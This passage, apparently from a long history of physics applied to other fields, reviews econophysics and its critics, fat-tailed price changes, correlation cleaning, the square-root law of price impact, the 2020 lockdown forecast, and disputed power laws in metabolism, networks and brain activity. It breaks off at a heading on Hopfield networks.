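|---|---|---|
| Physicists do not know the existing work in economics | Earlier research had anticipated many of their findings | Standard economics is false, so it is safer to ignore it |
| They resist rigorous statistics | They can mistake other skewed distributions for power laws | Economists force data into models chosen beforehand |
| They expect universal laws in many areas of the economy | They look for the same exponents everywhere | Agrees. Exponents for large price changes range from about 2 to 7 |
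| Their theories assume that something is conserved in exchange | Random exchange of money | Agrees that this is "silly", but says most leading groups do not assume it |

McCauley's argument against economics is stronger than his conclusion. He believed that the physicist M. F. M. Osborne had refuted the standard theory of supply and demand in 1977. If so, physicists should not build on that theory, but they would still need economists' data and experiments, and to know what others had tried. His own statistical advice was to deduce a model from the data. He warned that outside finance the data are so sparse that many unrelated models will fit, which is a reason to use more careful statistics. He also proposed replacing some of the economics courses in economics degrees with physics and mathematics.

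### Shalizi's diagnosis

Shalizi thought all four complaints were fair, and that able physicists made these mistakes because of their training. Statistical physicists spend much of it on phase transitions, where universality lets them replace a real material with a drastically simplified model and still get the right critical exponents. They implicitly learn that "details don't matter" and that results from toy models carry over to real systems. He did not believe it was a coincidence that so many econophysicists had studied critical phenomena.

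The other gap in statistical physicists' training is statistics. Experimenters analyse the measurements, and theorists work with the results. Theorists also interpret simulations, but they can run a simulation for longer if its results are unclear. An economist with 50 years of records has to get more out of the same data. Shalizi calls his account amateur sociology, and it is based on experience rather than measurement. His diagnosis fits the minority game best. The crash model depended on one particular network, so the statistical half of the diagnosis fits it better.

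Shalizi criticised economists too. He wrote that experiments contradict their assumption that people maximise expected utility, but that it is a tolerable approximation for simple decisions, just as classical physics is useful although false. He also thought econophysics contained too little physics, because econophysicists kept reusing the same random walks, power laws and models of magnets. The economists Masahisa Fujita, Paul Krugman and Anthony Venables had used ideas about pattern formation, the subject Turing founded, to model how cities grow out of individual decisions in markets. In June 2006 Shalizi could find only three citations of their work on the preprint server, one of them his own.

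His favourite example was another economist, John Sutton. Thermodynamics sets an upper limit on the efficiency of any heat engine without describing its parts, and Sutton looked for similar limits on the structure of industries. These limits were inequalities that must hold across a large class of models, and he found that they held in real industries. Like a physicist, Sutton ignored most of the details, but he first worked out which conclusions did not depend on them.

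### Ten years later

Economists and physicists both contributed to the isolation. Lux recalls submitting an ordinary statistical paper and receiving a referee's report with several pages attacking econophysics, apparently because he had worked with physicists on other projects. He also writes that many economists resented physicists who ignored their work but easily got attention in the popular press.

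Ormerod (2016), one of the four critics, returned to the subject in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*. He credited the field with important additions to knowledge but found that it still lacked influence with economists and policy makers. He wrote that physicists were still held back by their unfamiliarity with the economics literature and their weak statistics, and that many seemed to think good science would win recognition by itself, regardless of what policy makers wanted. McCauley had predicted in 2006 that econophysics would eventually replace standard economics in universities and boardrooms, but Bouchaud's 2019 essay was subtitled "Still fringe after 30 years?"

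## Physics results that lasted in finance and economics, 1999 to 2026

Some of physicists' work on markets has lasted much better than their models of random exchange and of crashes. Risk managers now expect extreme price changes, some investors filter stock correlations with mathematics from nuclear physics, and funds estimate the cost of a large order with a formula that physicists have checked on every heavily traded stock in Tokyo. These results all concern prices, for which data are plentiful. When a team that included a physicist forecast Britain's output during the 2020 lockdown, it also needed economists' data on industries.

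### Fat tails

If daily price changes followed a bell curve, a change of more than five standard deviations would happen about once in 7,000 years. The standard deviation, which measures the usual size of a change, is roughly 1% a day for a large share index. The S&P 500 fell by about 20% in one day in October 1987.

In 1963 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot found that cotton prices also made large jumps far more often than they would under a bell curve, and proposed that price changes follow a Lévy-stable law. If daily changes follow such a law independently of one another, monthly changes follow the same law at a larger scale. Stable laws other than the bell curve have power-law tails, meaning that the chance of a change larger than x falls as x^(−α), where α is less than 2. The variance is then infinite, so the average squared change never settles at a fixed value, however long the record.

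Large price changes are rarer than Mandelbrot's law predicts. In 1998 Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues analysed every trade in three US stock markets over two years (*Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*). They measured the tail exponent α as 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls, over changes of between two and a hundred standard deviations. With an exponent of 3, a change twice as large is eight times rarer. Mandelbrot's law had looked right because it fits smaller changes. *Long-Time Fluctuations in a Dynamical Model of Stock Market Indices* cites an exponent of 1.4 for the centre of the distribution, which would make a change twice as large only 2.6 times rarer. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* reports that this fit holds only up to about four standard deviations.

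An exponent above 2 also makes the variance finite, so the distribution of the sum of many changes should approach a bell curve, whereas a stable law would keep its shape. *Inverse cubic law of index fluctuation distribution in Indian markets* points out that the distribution does approach a bell curve over long periods.

Many physicists hoped that 3 was a universal exponent. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) reports values from 2.5 to 4 for different stocks and concludes that the pattern cannot be called a law. The difference matters for estimating risk, because a change ten times as large is about 300 times rarer if the exponent is 2.5 and 10,000 times rarer if it is 4. Some researchers fit curves that eventually fall faster than any power law. The lasting finding is that the tails are fat and the variance is probably finite.

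### Cleaning stock correlations

An investor who wants to spread risk needs to know which stocks move together. With 400 stocks there are 79,800 pairs, and over 1,600 days of prices even unrelated stocks will show chance correlations of around 0.025 in either direction. The standard method of choosing a low-risk portfolio, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, makes this problem worse. It selects the combination of stocks that would have varied least in the past, so it favours combinations in which the chance correlations happen to cancel out.

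Physicists had a way to work out how much of the pattern is accidental. In the 1950s Eugene Wigner modelled the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei as the eigenvalues of matrices (tables of numbers) filled at random. In a table of stock correlations, every stock is rescaled to have a variance of 1, and each eigenvalue is the variance of a particular portfolio whose squared weights add up to 1. There are as many eigenvalues as stocks, and their average is 1.

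If N stocks are unrelated, every true eigenvalue is exactly 1. But when we estimate the correlations from T days of prices, chance spreads the eigenvalues over a band whose edges, for large N and T, are

λ = (1 ± √(N/T))²

For 400 stocks and 1,600 days, √(N/T) is 0.5, so the band runs from 0.5² = 0.25 to 1.5² = 2.25. A portfolio at the bottom of the band appears to have a quarter of a single stock's variance, although their true variances are equal. Only eigenvalues outside the band need an explanation. For example, if every pair of stocks had a true correlation of 0.2, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1 + 399 × 0.2, or 81.

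In 1999 Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues, in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, compared the correlation matrix of 406 S&P 500 stocks over 1,309 days with what pure noise would produce. Noise alone would have given eigenvalues between 0.20 and 2.42. The largest measured eigenvalue was 25 times that upper limit, and the corresponding portfolio held all the stocks in roughly equal amounts, so it represented the market as a whole. About 94% of the eigenvalues fitted the noise formula after its variance was adjusted to allow for the real correlations. The other 6%, about 24 eigenvalues, accounted for 26% of the total variance. *Data clustering and noise undressing for correlation matrices* describes a similar split for 443 stocks over 1,599 days, almost the same proportions as in our example.

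The simplest way to clean the correlations is to keep the eigenvalues above the band and replace the others with their average. Suppose 20 of our 400 eigenvalues are above the band and add up to 150. The remaining 380 add up to 250, so each becomes 0.66. We then rebuild the table of correlations from the new eigenvalues, and no portfolio looks safe merely by accident. Bouchaud and his three co-authors on the 1999 paper all worked at a research company that soon merged with the hedge fund Capital Fund Management (CFM), so they had a commercial interest in getting this right.

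Economists already knew that stocks tend to rise and fall together. Physicists added a threshold for how much further structure to believe, which needs no assumptions about how traders behave. *Social Physics*, a manifesto by 22 researchers (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), lists it among the field's tools of practical value. But the threshold can miss weak patterns. In our example, a true eigenvalue of 1.5 or less leaves nothing outside the band, so the threshold would miss a group of six companies with correlations of 0.1 among themselves.

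### The square-root law of price impact

Buying a lot of a stock pushes its price up, so large investors split an order into many small ones and spread them over hours or days. On average, the whole order still moves the price by

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the order, V the volume that the market trades in a day, σ the daily volatility (the usual size of a day's price change) and Y a number of about 0.5. If σ is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%, and an order for 4% moves it by 0.2%. The price also follows a square root while the order is under way, so the buyer pays on average two-thirds of the final increase. An order four times as large therefore costs eight times as much in total.

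The economist Albert Kyle's standard model from 1985 instead makes impact proportional to size, and very small orders do seem to behave that way. The square-root formula also leaves out the time an order takes to execute, which Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, consider the deeper of its two odd properties. An order that makes up 1% of trading while it lasts has about the same impact as one of equal size executed ten times more slowly.

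Physicists disagreed about whether the exponent is exactly one half in every market, like the exponent at a critical point, or varies between markets. In two prominent theories, it varies. In the first, by the economist Xavier Gabaix and three physicists, the dealers who sell to a large buyer want compensation for the risk they take on, and the exponent is β − 1, where β describes the tail of the distribution of order sizes. In the second, by the physicist Doyne Farmer and colleagues, dealers try to set fair prices by guessing how much of an order is still to come, and the exponent is α − 1, where α describes the tail of the distribution of the number of pieces per order.

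Since β and α are typically about 1.5, both theories give an exponent of about one half for a typical stock. But Gabaix's theory predicts an exponent of 0.8 for a stock with β = 1.8. Earlier measurements could not show which theory was right. Most were based on a single bank's or fund's own trades, and their results varied. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) reviews these measurements, including the selection below.

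| Market | Years of data | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, four sets of data | 2001–2011 | 0.47 to 0.6 |
| Spanish shares | 2001–2004 | 0.7 |
| London shares | 2002–2004 | 0.5 |
| Futures | 2007–2010 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Bitcoin | 2011–2013 | 0.5 |
| Options, two sets of data | 2013–2018 | 0.4 to 0.56 |

### The Tokyo survey

The Tokyo Stock Exchange gave Sato and Kanazawa records of every order from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them follow individual trading accounts. They treated a trader's consecutive purchases on one day as a single large order, and did the same for sales. They then measured the exponent for every stock with more than 100,000 such orders. The exchange upgraded its system in 2015, so they analysed the periods before and after the upgrade separately, with 942 stocks in the first and 1,357 in the second. This gave 2,299 measurements, though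 many companies appear in both periods.

The mean measured exponent was 0.489, which becomes 0.500 after correction for a bias in the method. Without the correction, the result would rule out an exponent of one half, because the standard error was 0.0015 and the mean was seven standard errors too low. Sato and Kanazawa found the bias by simulating data that followed an exact square-root law. They kept the real timing of the orders, shuffled which were purchases and which were sales, and generated prices from a law with an exponent of exactly 0.5 plus random noise. Measured in the same way, the simulated stocks also had a mean of 0.489, so the method underestimates the exponent by about 0.011. The standard deviation of the individual measurements was 0.071 in the real data and 0.062 in the simulation.

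Most of the scatter is also measurement error, but perhaps not all of it. The gap between 0.062 and 0.071 could come from real differences between stocks, with a standard deviation of about 0.035, or from noise that the simple null model leaves out. The two rival theories fail in either case, because Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between each stock's exponent and either β or α.

This also weakens Gabaix and his co-authors' explanation of the fat tails. They had argued that if order sizes have a tail exponent of 1.5 and price impact grows as the square root of order size, price changes should have a tail exponent of 1.5/0.5 = 3. The arithmetic may still be relevant, but their explanation for the square root does not fit the Tokyo data.

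Nobody has done a comparable survey elsewhere. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) recovers the law for Paris stocks and European index futures, but from artificial orders made by grouping anonymous trades. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) also reconstructs orders from anonymous data, for Apple shares, and finds that a square root fits them clearly better than a straight line or a logarithm. But it fixed the exponent at one half in advance, so 0.45 or 0.55 might fit just as well. The law is plausible for other exchanges, but very well established for only one.

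The cause of the square-root law is much less certain. One candidate is the latent order book, a model that Bouchaud helped to develop. In this model, few people are willing to sell just above the current price, and the amount on offer grows in proportion to the distance from it. Pushing the price up by x therefore takes a volume proportional to x², so the price moves as the square root of the volume. But Bouchaud and colleagues concede that the model gives a clean square-root law only for orders that make up a large share of trading, whereas investors observe it for orders that make up a small share.

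In 2026 Julius Bonart proposed that the law follows from the unpredictability of prices. Bouchaud and two colleagues, all at CFM, reply that market participants would then have to work out which anonymous trades belong to the same investor. Bonart's idea also seems to imply that an order placed long after an investor's previous one should break the law. CFM's records appear to contradict this, and the three are checking them again.

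Bouchaud and colleagues prefer an argument about volume. Suppose a day's trading volume V consists of M equal orders of size Q, so Q/V = 1/M, and each order has a price impact of Yσ(Q/V)^δ. Each order then adds Y²σ²/M^(2δ) to the day's variance, and all M together add Y²σ² × M^(1−2δ). This total is independent of M only if δ is one half. The argument assumes that the total should not depend on M, and Bouchaud and colleagues say they still lack a reason for that.

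### Forecasting the 2020 lockdown

Farmer also took part in a very different project. When Britain went into lockdown in March 2020, economists needed to know how closures in one industry would affect the others. Input–output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other. The strictest way to use them assumes that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so halving any input halves the output. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals for staff and clients, so under this assumption closing restaurants would shut down the steel industry. Economists' usual alternative allows industries to substitute one input for another, but this implies that a steelmaker could replace some of its iron with restaurant meals.

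*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) avoids both absurdities. The researchers had industry analysts rate which inputs each of 55 industries could not do without for two months. In their model, an input shortage limits production only if the input is critical. Each simulated day, firms hire or dismiss workers, order supplies, produce what their stocks and staff allow, and update their inventories. They follow simple rules instead of calculating the best plan. Estimates of the initial shocks came from earlier research on which jobs people could do from home and how consumers would behave in a pandemic.

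*Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020) forecast that UK output in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The forecast came out on 21 May, a little over halfway through the quarter and before any official output figures for it existed. The Office for National Statistics first estimated the fall at 22.1%, then revised it to 21.8% in September. The median forecast from other institutions and firms had been a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England had forecast 30%.

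A single accurate total could be luck, and Pichler and colleagues investigated that possibility. Severe shocks combined with rigid input requirements make the simulated economy almost collapse, while mild shocks combined with easy substitution make the recession too small. An error in the assumed shocks could therefore cancel out an error in the assumed ease of substitution. The forecasts for individual industries, a harder test, were wrong by 14 percentage points on average. Even the revised model did badly on car manufacturing and air transport, though it ranked most industries well.

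The lockdown model has only one representative firm per industry. Agent-based models simulate many different firms and households. For years their builders mostly showed that the models could reproduce known patterns. Kertész and colleagues warn that many combinations of parameters can reproduce such patterns, and ask for tests on data the modellers have not used. Some models now undergo such tests. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues reported that their agent-based model of Austria, built from national accounts, census data and input–output tables, could compete with economists' standard forecasting models.

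### Econophysics as a style of inquiry

Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, calls econophysics "first and foremost a style of inquiry", rather than simply a transfer of physicists' tools into economics. Its practitioners start from data and are happy to learn from staring at graphs. They look for patterns that persist across scales, use toy models to suggest mechanisms, and expect interactions to produce behaviour that no individual intended.

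Starting from data worked well for physicists studying fat tails, but the exact symmetry across scales in Mandelbrot's theory did not hold up. Bouchaud accepts this, calling the stable law elegant but too rigid, and warns that the fashion for power laws can become superficial. Looking at graphs would not have settled the dispute over price impact, because exponents of 0.45 and 0.5 look much alike on a chart. Sato and Kanazawa needed a null model, and they measured β and α with a method that Shalizi, the critic of physicists' statistics, had helped devise.

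Bouchaud's defence is weaker for whole economies. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026), he writes that he would rather build minimal models than calibrate elaborate ones to make forecasts. In one example, diners prefer busy restaurants, so over a range of prices a restaurant can stay nearly full or nearly empty, depending on its history. He admits that there is "no smoking gun" for such models, meaning no precise prediction that data have clearly confirmed, but argues that the burden of proof should be on economists who assume equilibrium. The lockdown forecast is better evidence for his side, because it also came from a model that did not assume equilibrium, and it could have been wrong.

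## Power laws and critical points in biology, since 1997

The power laws that physicists found in markets have held up better than most of the explanations for them, and much the same happened in biology. From 1997, physicists and their collaborators reported power laws in animals' energy use, in the networks of molecules inside cells and in bursts of brain activity. Each time, they proposed a single explanation for a wide range of living things. A power law near a critical point is a sign that small-scale details no longer matter, but elsewhere it may have a more ordinary cause, or the data may not follow a power law at all.

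### Energy use and body mass

An animal's metabolic rate, B, is the energy it uses per unit of time. In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber compared 13 species, from a dove to a steer, and found that B grows as mass to the power of about 3/4. The exponent would be 2/3 if B were proportional to heat loss through the skin, because surface area grows as mass to the power 2/3 among animals of the same shape. With an exponent of 3/4, an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses 1,000 times as much energy, compared with 464 times for a 2/3 exponent. According to *A common origin for 3/4- and 2/3-power rules in metabolic scaling* (2015), Kleiber's rule became the leading hypothesis.

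In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent from the geometry of blood vessels. They assumed that capillaries are the same size in every animal, so metabolic rate B is proportional to their number, and that blood volume is proportional to body mass. The network also has to fill the body, so if a vessel splits into eight, each branch supplies an eighth of the volume and should be half as long. The branches together have the same cross-sectional area as the vessel they came from, which stops the pulse from reflecting at the junction.

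Joining eight of these networks to one new vessel gives a larger animal with eight times as many capillaries, so its metabolic rate B is eight times higher. The total cross-section at each level is also eight times larger, and the longest vessel, which holds much of the blood, is twice as long. Blood volume is therefore about 8 × 2 = 16 times larger, and so is body mass M. Since 8 = 16^(3/4), B is proportional to M^(3/4).

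The 3/4 exponent can be derived without regular branching. Jayanth Banavar, Amos Maritan and Andrea Rinaldo obtained it in 1999 by minimising the fluid needed to connect a central source to every point it supplies, as *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026) explains. *Exploration of Network Scaling* (2012) gives a general limit of D/(D+1) for efficient networks in D dimensions, which is 3/4 in three dimensions. An exponent of 3/4 would therefore not show that West, Brown and Enquist had the right mechanism.

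The exponent is also in doubt. Over a thousandfold range of mass, predictions from 2/3 and 3/4 differ by a factor of only 1.8, and the metabolic rates of species of similar mass can differ by that much. In 2001 Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, reanalysed six older collections of data on mammals and birds, including Kleiber's. They found little evidence for rejecting 2/3 in favour of 3/4, though the exponent seemed to increase among the largest mammals. Later researchers confirmed that the data for mammals curve upwards on logarithmic axes. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014) points out that this could explain why fits to different ranges of mass gave different exponents.

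West, Brown and Enquist's full theory predicts a curve, but it bends in the opposite direction to the data for mammals. In the narrowest vessels friction matters more, and the total cross-section grows at each split. This adds a volume of blood proportional to metabolic rate B, so body mass M = aB + bB^(4/3), where a and b are constants. The first term matters more in small animals, so the exponent should rise towards 1 as animals get smaller, but in mammals it falls. Theorists are still revising the assumptions. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026), for example, replaces the idealised branching and treats the link between blood volume and body mass as a measured fact. Large mammals use less energy per kilogram than small ones, but no single exponent fits all mammals.

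### How to test a power law

Kleiber's law relates two measured quantities, as AI's scaling laws do. The claims about networks and brains, like those about market returns, concern how often values of different sizes occur. For decades the usual evidence for such claims was a histogram that looked straight on logarithmic axes.

Many other distributions also look nearly straight on a plot with logarithmic axes. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, which happens when many random factors multiply together. Suppose the natural logarithm has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2. Between x = 15 and x = 150, the probability density falls by a factor of 78 but stays within 18% of a straight line joining the two ends. Between 15 and 1,500, it falls by a factor of about 23,000 and stays within a factor of two of the line, so noticing the bend would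 take very good data.

Data are usually sparsest in the tail, where they matter most for identifying a power law. If a power law has an exponent of 2.5, only about 3 values in 100 are more than ten times the minimum. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, the lognormal just described and an exponential distribution. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

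Fitting a line can also give the wrong exponent when the power law is real. Clauset and his co-authors generated 10,000 values with a true exponent of 2.5. A line through the histogram gave 1.39 ± 0.05, and logarithmically spaced bins gave 1.19 ± 0.02, so the error estimates offered no warning. They recommended choosing the exponent that makes the data most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. For n values x₁, x₂ and so on, all at least as large as a minimum x_min, the estimate is

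α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n. On the same 10,000 values it gave 2.50 ± 0.02.

Most real data follow a power law only above some threshold, if at all, so the analyst also has to find that threshold, x_min. The method fits a power law to the values above each candidate threshold, measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, and keeps the candidate with the smallest such gap. It then generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted law, fits each one afresh, and counts how many have a larger gap than the real data. If no more than 10% do, it rules out the power law.

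Passing this test means little by itself, because with 100 values or fewer the lognormal and exponential samples usually passed it too. The last step therefore compares how probable the data are under the power law and under alternative distributions, and checks whether chance could explain the difference. Sometimes it could, and the comparison is inconclusive. Clauset and his co-authors examined 24 published examples and found that some were consistent with a power law and others were not.

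### Hubs in cells

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that in the World Wide Web and other networks, the share of nodes with k connections fell roughly as a power law in k, so a few hubs had enormous numbers of connections. They called such networks scale-free, and their claim became one of the most influential of its kind. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) connects the idea's appeal to the success of power laws in explaining phase transitions.

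Their explanation was preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Suppose nodes join one at a time, each bringing m links, and the probability that a link goes to an existing node is proportional to that node's degree, the number of links it already has. When there are t nodes, the degrees add up to 2mt, so a node of degree k gains on average m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) links from the next arrival. Its degree therefore grows as the square root of time, and a node that joined at time s has about m√(t/s) links. It has more than k links only if s is less than t(m/k)², which is true of a fraction (m/k)² of the nodes. The share with exactly k links then falls as k^(−3). If each new node brings two links, about 1% of nodes have more than 20.

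Studies soon reported that biological networks were scale-free as well. One much-cited study covered the metabolic networks of 43 organisms, in which the nodes are molecules and the links are reactions. Another reported that a cell is more likely to die if it loses a hub protein. *Coordinative structures as scale-free networks*, published in July 2026, still presents both as established findings.

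In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied the statistical tests to 928 networks, about half of them biological. Many networks yield several lists of degrees, such as one for incoming links and one for outgoing. To qualify for any category except "Strongest", a network needed at least half of its lists to meet the standard.

| Category | Requirement | Share of networks |
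|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival distribution fits better than a power law | 46% |
| Weakest | The test does not rule out a power law | 29% |
| Weak | As above, with at least 50 nodes in the power-law range | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Strongest | At least 90% of the network's lists are Strong | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

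A lognormal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of the networks. Among biological networks, 63% were Not Scale Free and 6%, mostly metabolic networks, were in the Strongest category. Fungal growth patterns, which one would not expect to have hubs, made up 28% of the whole collection, but leaving them out raised the collection's Strongest share only to 5%.

Barabási answered the preprint in March 2018 with *Love is All You Need*. He argued that theory predicts a pure power law only in idealised models. Real nodes age, disappear and differ in attractiveness, and each effect changes the distribution in a known way. He called the percentage thresholds arbitrary, since a citation network could fail them because journals limit its outgoing links. He also found in the preprint's appendix that no artificial network grown by preferential attachment had reached the Strongest category, while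 about half of the purely random ones had counted as Weak.

The lower categories mean little because they let random networks through, but that makes them too lenient, not too strict. The published paper also includes a lenient version of the survey in which one suitable list was enough. Networks grown by preferential attachment then reached the top category, as they should, but only 18% of the real networks did.

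Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, proposed a looser and more precise definition. They required only that the distribution approach a power law at very large degrees, whatever its shape at smaller degrees. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks they studied were scale-free. But they acknowledged that their cut-off was arbitrary and that no finite set of data can test whether a distribution meets such a definition. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) used a method from the study of critical points. It compared smaller samples of each network with the whole, and in many cases found the scaling expected of a scale-free network.

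Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks the two camps mean different things by "scale-free". One means an ideal that applies to infinitely large networks, and the other means a property of actual data. For many purposes, such as predicting how easily a disease will spread, the important property is that some nodes have far more links than most, and a lognormal distribution can have that property too. The exponents are also uncertain. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, fitted power laws in two ways to 3,440 lists of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 10.6% of them, the two estimates of the exponent fell on opposite sides of 3, the threshold for whether the variance would be infinite in an infinitely large network.

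The most damaging evidence in biology concerns how the data were gathered. Researchers have studied proteins linked to cancer far more than others, and so have found more partners for those proteins. A protein used as bait in a large experiment also tends to collect false partners. *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias* examined thousands of protein networks and found that these biases are enough to produce the observed power law. The real network in the cell may still have hubs, but we cannot infer the distribution of its connections from the shape of the published networks. Smith, Kim and Walker (2021), in *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks*, applied Broido and Clauset's methods to biochemistry and found few scale-free networks there either.

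### Neuronal avalanches

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded electrical activity in slices of rat cortex kept alive in a dish. The activity came in bursts, which they called neuronal avalanches, separated by silence. The number of bursts of size s fell roughly as s^(−3/2), so a burst ten times as large was about 32 times rarer.

In a simple critical process, the sizes of bursts of activity follow a power law with exponent 3/2. Suppose each active neuron activates σ others on average. If σ is less than 1, a burst that starts with one neuron involves 1/(1 − σ) activations on average, which is 10 if σ = 0.9 and 100 if σ = 0.99. If σ is greater than 1, some bursts never stop. At the critical point, σ = 1, bursts of every size occur, and their durations follow a power law with exponent 2. Theorists argued that a brain at this point would transmit and store the most information, so evolution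 might have tuned brains to be critical.

Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, looked for the same power laws where there was no critical point. They first simulated a standard network of neurons in a state where inhibition repeatedly silences activity. The network recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, whereas a critical system recovers slowly. Their second model had no connections between neurons. Its 2,000 neurons fired independently, but their firing rates rose and fell together at random.

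| System | Exponent for size | Exponent for duration |
|---|---|---|
| Theory at the critical point | 1.5 | 2 |
| Connected network, away from the critical point | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| Unconnected neurons with a shared rate | 1.47 | 1.9 |

Both models passed the statistical test for a power law because a shared rate alone makes the population alternate between silence and activity. When the rate changes slowly, the probability that a burst lasts τ time steps is proportional to 1/[(τ + 1)(τ + 2)], which is close to τ^(−2) for long bursts.

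Some evidence from living animals was even weaker. Researchers had often counted negative peaks in the voltage around neurons, because these accompany firing. Positive peaks, which do not depend on firing, gave the same power laws. When Nima Dehghani and colleagues analyzed the firing of individual cells in cats, monkeys and humans, they found no power law.

### Criticality from a hidden influence

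A shared influence can also produce Zipf's law, another supposed sign of criticality. Under this law, an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word in a text occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Patterns of activity in groups of neurons seem to follow it. In *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010), Thierry Mora and William Bialek, one of the physicists who measured positional information in the fly, showed that, in a large system, Zipf's law is mathematically equivalent to a kind of critical point.

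Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, showed how easily Zipf's law can arise. Suppose 100 units are each on or off and do not affect one another. If each unit's probability of being on is fixed at one half, every pattern is equally likely and there is no Zipf's law. If instead something unobserved, such as the brightness of a scene, changes this probability for all the units together from moment to moment, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then every number of active units from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101. That probability is split equally among the patterns with that number of active units.

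| Units on | Patterns | Probability of each | Rank of the last one | Rank × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 2 | 1 in 101 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 1 or 99 | 200 | 1 in 10,100 | 202 | 0.020 |
| 2 or 98 | 9,900 | 1 in 499,950 | 10,102 | 0.020 |
| 3 or 97 | 323,400 | 1 in 16,331,700 | 333,502 | 0.020 |

Rank times probability is almost constant, which is Zipf's law, even though nobody tuned anything and the units never interacted. Schwab and his co-authors proved that the result holds much more generally for large systems, provided the hidden influence varies widely enough. In simulations of 200 units that differed from one another, the slope on logarithmic axes was −1.012, compared with −1 for Zipf's law. When the units also interacted at random, the slope was −1.011.

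They also analysed recordings from a motion-sensitive neuron in a blowfly watching a moving stimulus. The neuron's firing patterns followed Zipf's law closely, as did those of a simulated neuron that only responded to the same stimulus and paused for about two milliseconds after each spike. They suggested making the stimulus vary less to test whether Zipf's law disappears.

Even a system at a real critical point may not show Zipf's law. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) simulated a version of the Ising model in which every unit interacts with every other. At the critical point, the fluctuations were too small to produce a visible Zipf's law. For systems of that type, Zipf's law is better evidence of a hidden influence than of criticality.

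### The critical brain in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of the critical brain accepted part of this criticism. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen said that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". His group relied instead on a relation between exponents. At a critical point, the average size of a burst should grow as its duration raised to the power (α − 1)/(τ − 1), where α is here the exponent for duration and τ the exponent for size. Touboul and Destexhe's connected network failed this test, since the predicted power was 2.64 and the measured power was 1.50.

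Hengen's group also did an experiment that could have contradicted their hypothesis. They recorded from the visual cortex of rats for nine days and blocked vision in one eye. The signs of criticality disappeared and then returned within about two days, as one would expect if the brain regulates its distance from a critical point. But in 2021 Destexhe and Touboul reported that two systems without a critical point could pass all the usual tests for criticality, including the relation between exponents. The rats' brains were clearly restoring something, but the evidence that it was criticality depends on how reliable those tests are.

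The claims have since grown. In a 2025 review, which they discussed with The Transmitter (2025), Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew argued that criticality is a set point the brain maintains, much as the body maintains its temperature. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls it "the optimal computational state of the brain" and says brain scans can measure how close a person is to it. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (2026) describes a heated debate and says the hypothesis may not account for all the experimental data. *From structure to experience*, an October 2026 paper on consciousness, nevertheless treats critical dynamics as well supported and lists neuronal avalanches first among the evidence.

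## Physicists' theories of how neural networks learn, since 1982

In 1982, Hopfield, who had worked out kinetic proofreading in the 1970s, used the physics of magnets to explain how a network of neurons might store memories. Physicists have proposed theories of artificial networks ever since. Hopfield's theory led to exact results, but about networks that engineers seldom use. Two broader theories of deep learning, one based on renormalization and the other on information, attracted a lot of attention but did badly in later tests. The most useful result was the scaling laws published in 2020. These were curves fitted to measurements, and the best-known advice drawn from them was wrong.

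### Hopfield's memory network

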